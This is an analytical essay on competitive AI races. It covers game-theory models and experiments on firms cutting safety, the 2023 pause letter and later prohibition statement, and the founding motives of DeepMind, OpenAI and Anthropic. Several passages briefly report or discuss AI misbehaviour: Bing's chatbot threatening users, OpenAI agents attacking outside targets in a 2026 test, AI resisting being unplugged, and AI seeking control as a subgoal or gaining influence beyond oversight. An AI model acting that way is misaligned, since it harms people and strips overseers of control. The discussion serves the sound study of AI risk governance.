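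### A disaster that everyone shares

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the danger of a shared catastrophe won't make racers stop, however large it is. If a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, each player faces the same loss whether it races or stops, so the loss cancels out of its decision.

This reasoning holds only for a firm that cannot affect the risk. Suppose that deploying an AI system early gains a firm 10, and that a catastrophe would cost it 1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent whatever the firm does, it expects to lose 50 either way, so it deploys and takes the 10. It would do the same if a catastrophe cost it a million. But if deploying raises the chance from 5 to 7 per cent, the firm expects to lose another 20, which is more than it gains, so it waits. The reasoning therefore roughly fits a minor company far behind the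 leaders, but not one of the two or three leading companies.

The firm in the example compares two risks to itself. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies a similar comparison to states. In this model, produced for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk. The first country to reach AGI receives one payoff, and the other receives a second payoff that reflects the benefits of adopting the technology later. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived disadvantage of hurrying, both countries tend to accelerate. If the disadvantage is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

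Abraham and colleagues call the model neutral because both those who want to accelerate and those who want to slow down can put their own estimates into it. But it assumes that exactly one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, which is disputed. The model therefore compares a faster race with a slower one, and can't be used to work out whether the two countries might agree not to finish. It also gives both countries the same beliefs about the danger, which leaves out the case in which a confident country pressures a worried one into racing.

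### Races without a finish line

In each of these models, there is a moment when someone wins the race. Real companies, however, have released one AI system after another, with profits and risks at every stage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) represents this continuing competition as a game between two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full racing). Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate between those two speeds. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk tends to grow as the leading firm moves further above it.

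In this game, pacing means advancing no faster than safety does. Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced, and safety advances at half racing speed. By pacing, the firms give up half that growth, or 5 per cent a year. If they start level with each other and with safety, they are better off pacing together than racing together when the effective risk of disaster from racing is above 5 per cent a year. The actual risk rises as they race, and the effective risk is the constant yearly risk that would make racing equally unattractive.

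Each firm might still be tempted to break away and take profits from the other, so shared interest alone does not guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low, while only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can last, as in an assurance game. Competition therefore need not lead to recklessness once rivals can watch each other and respond. Pacing can last without any government involvement, even if firms care only about their own profits. It would be easier still if they also cared about the harm to the public.

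Faster progress in safety research favours pacing over racing, because firms give up less by holding back. But when risk rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety knowledge, racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. A pause doesn't bring immediate safety, because models that are already too capable stay dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

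In this model, too, the leader is the first to hold back. A firm that is behind always races until it catches up, because the model assumes that danger depends only on the most capable system. The leader may race some way beyond the safe level and then wait. This fits the example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, in which the leader determined the final risk under pressure from the follower. But the assumption understates the danger from followers, since a less capable system can also do damage if handled carelessly.

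The analysis covers two firms whose strengths grow in the same way and takes the speed of safety research as given. If a racing company moves its best safety researchers to product work, pacing has a further benefit that the model leaves out.

### Whether rivals should know more about each other

The 2013 result on information seems to count against inspections and public reports, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dispute it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They argue that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, because the contest is nearly settled, while states that discover they are close cut their safety drastically. On balance, public information is less risky than private information in their model, except when the race is highly decisive.

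A race is decisive if a small lead in performance makes a large difference to who wins. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins, however small the lead. The two models therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Information is dangerous mainly in races where a tiny lead decides the winner, and even there the 2013 report found exceptions when enmity was low. In a market where customers still buy the second-best AI system, openness is more likely to help.

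Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this added danger because it assumes, for simplicity, that only the winner affects safety.

Rivals' ability to keep an agreement also depends on what they know about each other's progress. In one version of their game, Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deployment. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to stop pacing. The 2013 model cannot show this effect because its teams choose only once and cannot respond to each other, but Armstrong and colleagues did write in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

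Both results can be true of the same industry. Without an agreement, a company that learns a rival is close behind may cut tests out of fear. Under an agreement, the company learns from the same report that its rival has not pulled ahead. Disclosure is therefore safer when combined with an agreed limit than on its own.

### When care brings in customers

In all these models, firms give up speed or profit for safety, but in practice they don't always have to. A business won't pay much for an agent that deletes its files, so a developer that prevents this has a better product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to spend considerable amounts on preventing many kinds of accident, and that this spending is hard to separate from spending on ordinary improvements in quality.

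It makes an exception for rare catastrophes, where it finds that companies neglect the research needed to investigate and reduce the risk. Its evidence is a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These press reports suggest neglect but don't measure what the firms spend. The distinction is persuasive because customers notice frequent small failures and punish the seller, but they can't notice a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The assumption that safety slows companies down is therefore wrong for many ordinary accidents but plausible for loss of control, the subject of the warnings.

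In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competition can lead firms to deploy a risky system too early or too late. Firms deploy too early when the first-mover advantage is strong, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But they may also wait too long, each hoping to learn from a rival's experiments rather than its own.

Waiting to learn from the first mover's mistakes works only for those who survive them. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies the idea of a "break-in period" to rivalry between states. This is the time just after a new capability appears, when errors are most likely. States could get through this period more safely by waiting, but intense security competition can make them deploy before it ends. A company might gladly let a competitor find the faults in a new kind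 of software, but a general who expects a rival to use a new weapon first has less reason to wait.

### Experiments with people

All of the results so far come from models whose players calculate perfectly. Since 2019, The Anh Han and colleagues have instead used evolutionary models, in which players follow simple rules and copy those who do better. In these models too, the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive. In 2024 Han and a colleague began to test the idea on people.

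In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the race, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the players shared them if they tied.

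A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 90 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60 per cent chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they did not. People's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices either. Unsafe choices were common throughout. The 10 per cent group, added later, differed from the other two. According to the paper's discussion, people played Unsafe less often where the risk was higher, but one of its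 captions gives the opposite direction.

The two researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was imitation. In a simple analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This matches the fear that one company's shortcuts spread to its rivals. But players' choices depend on everything that has happened earlier in the race, so the figure does not measure the effect of a single Unsafe move. In a further analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the association was much weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

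The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both sides had just played Safe, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. This may be because players who get ahead by taking risks keep taking them.

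The payoffs also limit how far the experiment's results apply to catastrophe. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would finish with 68 each if no setback occurred, or about 61 on average when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. In that group, hurrying together was slightly better than being careful together, so there was no dilemma. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, the average fell to about 7. Many people still took the risk, but they were risking only their own winnings.

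Players had also departed from the earlier evolutionary model. Many opened with an Unsafe move and then responded to what the opponent did, a pattern that such models had often left out. Fernández Domingos and Han built a new version with four rules: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move after opening with either Safe or Unsafe. When simulated players strongly tend to switch to more successful rules, always Unsafe does best at low risk, the Unsafe opening followed by copying does best at medium risk, and the Safe opening followed by copying does best at high risk. The model best fitted the real players' behaviour when success had very little influence on these switches. With the best-fitting value, a player has only about a 52 per cent chance of switching to a rule that earns 10 units more, compared with 50 per cent if success had no influence.

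## 2023 to 2025: Open letters, resignations and the dispute over motives

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022. Within months, large companies were openly racing to release rival products. Warnings that had come from a few specialists now came from some of the most cited scientists in the field, and soon from the heads of AI companies. The scientists and executives agreed that the danger was serious, but gave different accounts of its causes and asked for different remedies.

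### From a warning to a call for a pause

Barten and Yampolskiy published their essay on uncontrollable AI in *TIME* on 27 February 2023, just after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had threatened some of its users. They cited a survey in which nearly half of 731 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely negative outcome. By their count, only about 100 people were working on preventing one.

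Most of the essay concerned the machine itself, as Wiener's and Good's warnings had. Barten and Yampolskiy discussed companies when they asked whose values an aligned AI would serve. They linked Facebook's algorithms, which were optimized for revenue, to violence against the Rohingya, and noted that Elon Musk had fired Twitter's whole ethical AI team. These examples suggest that a company might put a controlled AI to bad use, but they don't show that competition will produce an uncontrolled one. The two writers asked for more safety researchers, work on regulation and honesty with the public, but did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

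That request came a month later in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter described AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. It called on all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

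During the pause, the companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce, and other work on AI could continue. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, headed the list, followed by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu signed, as did Omohundro, Yampolskiy and The Anh Han, who models AI races. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping.

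The Future of Life Institute explained its reasoning in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It believed that the companies "themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to continue, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. This reasoning treats the race as an assurance game, but the letter named no one to verify that companies kept the commitment. If the race were instead a prisoner's dilemma, the commitment would also have needed a penalty for breaking it, which only governments could provide.

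The companies' leaders did not accept the offer. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", although his company had written that developers might one day need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, agreed with the letter on regulation but not on a moratorium. These replies do not show whether the two men did not want a pause or wanted one but expected rivals to refuse.

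### What the six months were for

Critics asked where the letter's limit lay and whom it would help. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute answered that a limit could apply to the amount of computation used in a training run, which most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power.

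Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would hold OpenAI back while its competitors improved their own models, and that many of the signatories worked for those competitors. To a similar worry about other countries, the institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. But six months might also be too short to make AI safer. The institute admitted that the reforms it wanted would take longer, and hoped that the pause would get the companies talking and build political will. It cited a 1975 conference at Asilomar, where biologists who had halted experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them, but unlike the AI companies, those biologists were not defending market share.

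Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, refused to sign. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that a pause would have to include the whole world, and he asked who would have monitored it. He also thought a long pause could make the race worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving, so after ten years a lone programmer might have the power of a data centre at home, and the race would no longer be limited to a few leaders who knew each other.

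Models of AI races lend some support to this fear, since more competitors usually mean less care. But the pause proposed in the letter was for six months. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the computing power a given sum could buy was growing 1.4-fold each year. At that rate, it would grow by about 18 per cent in six months and 29-fold in ten years. Even 29-fold growth would not let a programmer at home match a data centre, unless training methods also kept improving at the paper's rate of 2.5-fold a year.

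No six-month pause took place. When the six months were nearly up, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead". The letter did not bind its signatories, and Musk, who had signed it, went on to run his own leading AI company, xAI.

Axios nevertheless credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Since its publication, voters had repeatedly told pollsters they were concerned, the White House had obtained voluntary safety promises from companies, and Britain had called a summit on the most advanced models. It is uncertain how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT alone gave the public and politicians plenty of reason to pay attention. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had hurt its own cause. He accused its writers of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility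 with the developers whose help they needed.

Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, considered the White House promises "not nearly up to the task". He pointed out that China required companies to get approval before releasing chatbots, which proved that governments could slow them down if they wanted to. But China's rules covered products, while the letter had asked for a halt to training.

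### Hinton's account of Google and Microsoft

Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google at the start of May 2023 after about a decade there. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason, but he also wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. According to The Guardian's *Godfather of AI leaves Google to speak freely about misinformation* (2023), he thought this changed when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine and Google began to worry about its own search business.

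Hinton blamed competition rather than his former employer. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying that Google had "acted very responsibly". Sara Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports his remark at a conference that under capitalism "you can't stop Google [from] competing with Microsoft". He thought that competition between countries such as the United States and China made development just as inevitable.

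Hinton gave an insider's account of Google, a cautious company, changing course in response to a rival, much like the imitation in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. But he was describing how quickly Google released its products. Although faster release leaves less time for testing, it does not prove that Google tested less carefully.

Other evidence suggested that companies were taking less care. In the week the pause letter became public, Fortune (2023) relayed a report that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all shrunk their AI ethics teams. But technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since the previous year, so the cuts may have had more to do with saving money than with the race to build AI.

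Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He told CNN that "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". Fortune (2023) quotes him as calling a pause "utterly unrealistic" and asking for spending on safety comparable to spending on development. He consoled himself about his own part in creating the technology with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it.

But Hinton also said that everyone was "in the same boat" and ought to be able to cooperate, since an AI takeover would be bad for all of them. His two positions are compatible if distrust, rather than a wish to win at any cost, is what prevents cooperation. Two years later, he signed a call for a prohibition.

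### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the heads of the three leading AI companies, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement was a single sentence, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and, by the count of Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 others also signed. Altman had criticised the pause letter but could accept this statement partly because, as Fortune (2023) observed, it did not call for a pause.

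The statement does not mention companies, competition or governments. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control either. A signatory could believe that terrorists were the main danger, or that the best protection was for their own company to finish first. The statement is therefore good evidence that many experts took the risk of extinction seriously, but not that they blamed a race to develop AI. The interim report adds that the likelihood of extreme failures of control was still highly contentious, and that expert opinion cannot replace research.

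The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. That can help in an assurance game, where each party prefers to cooperate if the others do. But a company also needs to know what its rivals will do about the danger. The chief executives who signed learned only that the others saw the danger, because signing did not require any of them to change course.

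### The demands in *Science*

The journal *Science* published the paper by Bengio and colleagues on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors included Hinton, Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper described in more detail than the earlier documents how competition could lead to a loss of control.

According to the paper, if no one finds a reliable method of making AI safe, developers must "either risk creating unsafe systems or falling behind competitors" who accept more risk. Competition could also weaken human oversight of AI already in use. Companies, governments and armed forces that keep paying people to check AI systems' decisions may lose to those that stop, once the systems work faster and more cheaply than people. AI would then gain influence without seizing it. Developers could also collect the rewards and leave society to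 deal with the consequences, which the paper described as an externality.

The paper's proposals were more specific than those of 2023. It called on major companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. It also called on governments to give outside auditors full access to the most powerful models from the start of development, and to prepare to license exceptionally capable systems and halt work on them when worrying abilities appeared.

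The paper proposed that these rules tighten automatically when AI reached certain levels of ability, and relax if progress slowed. This partly answers the complaint that the pause letter was vague about what should be paused, because a rule tied to abilities restricts no one until it is needed. However, such rules depend on tests that can detect those abilities, and the paper acknowledged that existing tests could reveal a danger but not reliably rule one out. It therefore put the burden of proof on developers. Like makers of aircraft and medical devices, they would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument that their plans kept risks within limits set by the government.

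A rule for all companies would also keep one that spent so much on safety from falling behind its rivals. But the paper only asked companies to spend the one-third share, and regulators did not yet have most of the powers it described.

### Present harms and corporate power

The pause letter drew sharp criticism from people whose work it cited. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, had criticised the biases and environmental costs of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the four wrote that the harms of AI were already present and resulted from "the acts of people and corporations". Their examples, quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, were exploited workers,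 data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and fair treatment of workers.

The four critics of the pause letter did not deny that there was a race, but they called it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and rejected the idea that society could only choose how fast to run. Their account of the causes is close to the one in the warnings, but they wanted to keep attention on the companies that build and sell the products rather than on the "powerful digital minds" mentioned in the letter.

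In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that people in the movement behind the letter had presented human-level AI as humanity's saviour, that billionaires and companies had believed them, and that the same people were now complaining about the speed of development. If Torres is right, their excitement about the technology helped to start the race and they are partly responsible for the danger, but that would not make the danger less real.

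The Future of Life Institute replied that concerns about present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive", and Bengio and colleagues later argued that the two kinds of harm often had similar causes and solutions. The two sides' demands overlapped, since the pause letter requested audits, liability and the labelling of synthetic media, all of which would help with the harms that its critics described. Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind later signed a statement whose supporters held that present harms and uncertain future ones both needed urgent attention, as VentureBeat reported.

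That does not fully answer the critics, because politicians and journalists have limited time. Digital-rights campaigners complained in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* that technology executives and their publicists had defined the risks for far too long. If executives choose which risks to discuss, they may prefer talking about a future catastrophe to facing lawsuits over what their products do now.

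### Whether warnings protect large companies

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, accused large technology companies of spreading fear for profit. Business Insider reported him as saying that these companies hoped to provoke strict regulation with the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct". He said that some of them would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. OODA Loop quoted him as calling the fear "a weapon for lobbyists". Hinton answered that his own case did not fit the theory, because he had left Google so that he could speak freely.

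Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more careful version of the charge. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models, according to another report in Business Insider. This could be true even if Hinton's resignation showed he was sincere, because a sincere warning can still lead to a rule that favours large companies. Meta also had an interest in the dispute, since it released open models and stood to lose from rules against them.

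The journalist Garrison Lovely tested the theory in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024 by collecting what technology executives had said about extinction. He reasoned that if such warnings helped big companies, their leaders should be repeating them. Most had instead played down the risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea overhyped, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have set binding safety rules, and the governor vetoed it.

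Altman's statements also changed. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but by November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". Lovely attributed such changes mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the companies grew. A reader suggested that Altman had used the fear to win support for OpenAI and dropped it when it became inconvenient, and Lovely largely accepted that this might have happened.

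This is strong evidence against a general conspiracy but only weak evidence against LeCun's version, which depends more on the content of a rule than on anyone's motives. Bengio and colleagues wanted the strictest scrutiny for the few models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and light treatment for small models and academic research. Such rules would apply first to the largest companies. They could still restrict open models as powerful as the leading commercial ones, because no one can recall a model the public has downloaded.

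### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

LeCun also rejected the premise that control would be difficult. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a magazine article he co-wrote, he argued that humans want to dominate each other because evolution gave them a survival instinct, and that AI never had to evolve. In 2023 he added that even among people the cleverest do not usually rule. His example, as summarised by The Decoder, was that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. In a January 2024 interview with Time, he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterous".

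LeCun is right that intelligence does not by itself create a wish for power. But Omohundro's chess robot needed no such wish to resist being unplugged, and Hinton made the same point about AI in general in May 2023, saying that an AI able to set its own subgoals would soon find control useful for almost any other goal. A reply to LeCun on the forum LessWrong, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, noted that even animals often dominate others to get something else, such as food or mates. LeCun's argument from evolution does not address power sought as a means to other goals. Addressing it would take evidence about how trained systems behave when they pursue long tasks, and there was little of that in 2023.

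Perrigo records that when LeCun said the smartest people do not seek to lead, his interviewer replied that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power. LeCun answered that this urge has nothing to do with intelligence. He may be right, but competition that rewards ambition can still put ambitious people in charge, and a market may likewise favour the most persistent AI agents.

LeCun's position on regulation followed from his confidence. Fortune (2023) quotes him as supporting regulation of products but seeing no point in regulating research and development. Regulating only products would not cover serious harm that AI does before it is sold, as when OpenAI agents attacked outside targets during a test in 2026.

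### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The 2023 letter had instead set a minimum period. The statement's target was also narrower, because human-level AI that did not greatly exceed people would remain legal. The preamble, quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, blamed many leading companies' stated goal of building superintelligence within a decade.

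The supporters came from a much wider range of politics and professions than in 2023. They included Bengio, Hinton, Russell, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, and by mid-2026 it listed 134,015. The signatories it highlighted included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not those companies' chief executives.

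The signatories disagreed about what the demand meant. Russell said it only required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. If no one knows how to prove that superintelligence is controllable, a safety requirement is in practice a ban until someone does.

The institute published a poll of Americans with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".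 This goes beyond the result, since people can be undecided or want some rules and still want their country to win. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence of support for the statement, although it comes from an organisation campaigning for that answer.

Public support did not bring a prohibition, and the companies kept building more capable models. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that in 2026 the companies' staff and chief executives began to ask for slower progress. It also reported that critics again objected that China would not wait, that the companies could simply stop, and that large firms wanted to keep out small ones.

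## 2010 to spring 2026: Companies founded to avoid a reckless race

Hinton's "normal excuse" was that somebody else would have built the technology if he hadn't. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic saw the same idea as a reason to start a company. They wanted careful people to build human-level AI if it was coming anyway, but each new company also gave the existing ones another rival.

### "Someone other than Google"

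Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as he recalled in a 2019 post for DeepMind. Legg already thought AI was dangerous, and in a 2011 interview he ranked it as the greatest risk of the century. But according to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, Peter Thiel, who invested £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million, had said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that runaway machine intelligence would take too long to arrive.

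Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. It then set up an AI ethics board, but neither company would reveal who sat on it, so outsiders could not judge whether the board could overrule a commercial decision.

Google's position troubled Sam Altman, who was running the start-up investor Y Combinator. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, he wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose results would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the email. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders had considered a public charity the most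 effective way to make AGI benefit everyone.

In the email, Altman proposed a new laboratory because another company might otherwise be first, which is unusually direct evidence that rivalry affected a decision. Whether the new laboratory made the world safer depends on how much more careful it was than its rivals. The simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, that enmity is at its highest and that skill counts for little. In that case, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. But the model also assumes that all teams have the same motives, so a founder who expects to be more careful than the others, or to make them more careful, can reasonably hope for a lower risk than the model predicts.

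### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". To avoid being one more competitor in such a race, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

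A believable promise of this kind could make a race much safer. In the earlier example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the stronger team could not raise its safety level above 0.3 without letting the weaker team overtake it. If the weaker team withdrew, the stronger team could take every precaution and still finish first.

But the promise applies only when a rival is ahead, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether that rival deserved its help. By early 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic was 70 or 80 per cent confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that people can do remotely. Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. When two companies both expect to succeed soon, neither has to regard the other as the leader, and in the models a close race is the most dangerous kind.

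The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because OpenAI thought that advocating safety would not be enough to influence the outcome. OpenAI would therefore have to race until it was time to stop, and by then its staff, customers and investors would expect it to win.

### Why OpenAI needed investors

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when he and some colleagues found that fairly simple training methods produced better models across all kinds of intellectual task if they used more data and computation. This pattern made AI very expensive. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said they found it in 2019 and 2020 on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would still hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion.

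Donors seldom give a charity billions of dollars, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

In 2025 OpenAI reorganised again, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said the change would help it "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission". OpenAI also said that the nonprofit would stay in control and hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, and that the mission must always guide decisions about safety. Not For Private Gain's *November update* compared the old and new arrangements and found that the Charter had survived, including the promise to stop and assist, as had the commitment to a majority-independent board. But it also found that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI once OpenAI had developed it.

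The reason OpenAI gave for the reorganisation was its need for money, not competition. Competition probably contributed indirectly, since a laboratory without rivals could have grown on a smaller budget. The reorganisation still weakened the founders' original safeguard against the profit motive at the point where they had expected it to matter most.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) did not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June. Altman wrote instead that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This statement covers more situations than the Charter's promise because it does not require a rival to be ahead. It also commits OpenAI to less, because Altman named no event that would start such a period.

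### Anthropic's split from OpenAI

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they did not feel OpenAI's leaders were taking seriously the need to make AI controllable and to manage its effects. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company exists because it believes that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody can be confident it will go well.

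According to Amodei, Anthropic had a first version of its model Claude shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but delayed the release by about six months because it was unsure that the model was safe and that it wanted "to be the ones to kind of kick off a race". He believes the delay hurt the company commercially. OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway, which shows how little one company's restraint can achieve.

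Amodei called the years since the split "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. But the two companies competed for the same customers and staff, so each affected what the other did. Critics say Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and employees the impression that the company would not push the limits of AI capability. Anthropic later released models that it described as pushing those limits.

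### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped to change the race by taking part in it. In announcing its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) defined a "race to the top" as one that gives companies reasons to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them. Dubach sets out the reasoning in *Two Anthropics*. If careful companies fall behind, careless ones decide what the most advanced AI is like. A careful company at the front can hire the best safety researchers, speak to lawmakers with authority, and show rivals that its methods work.

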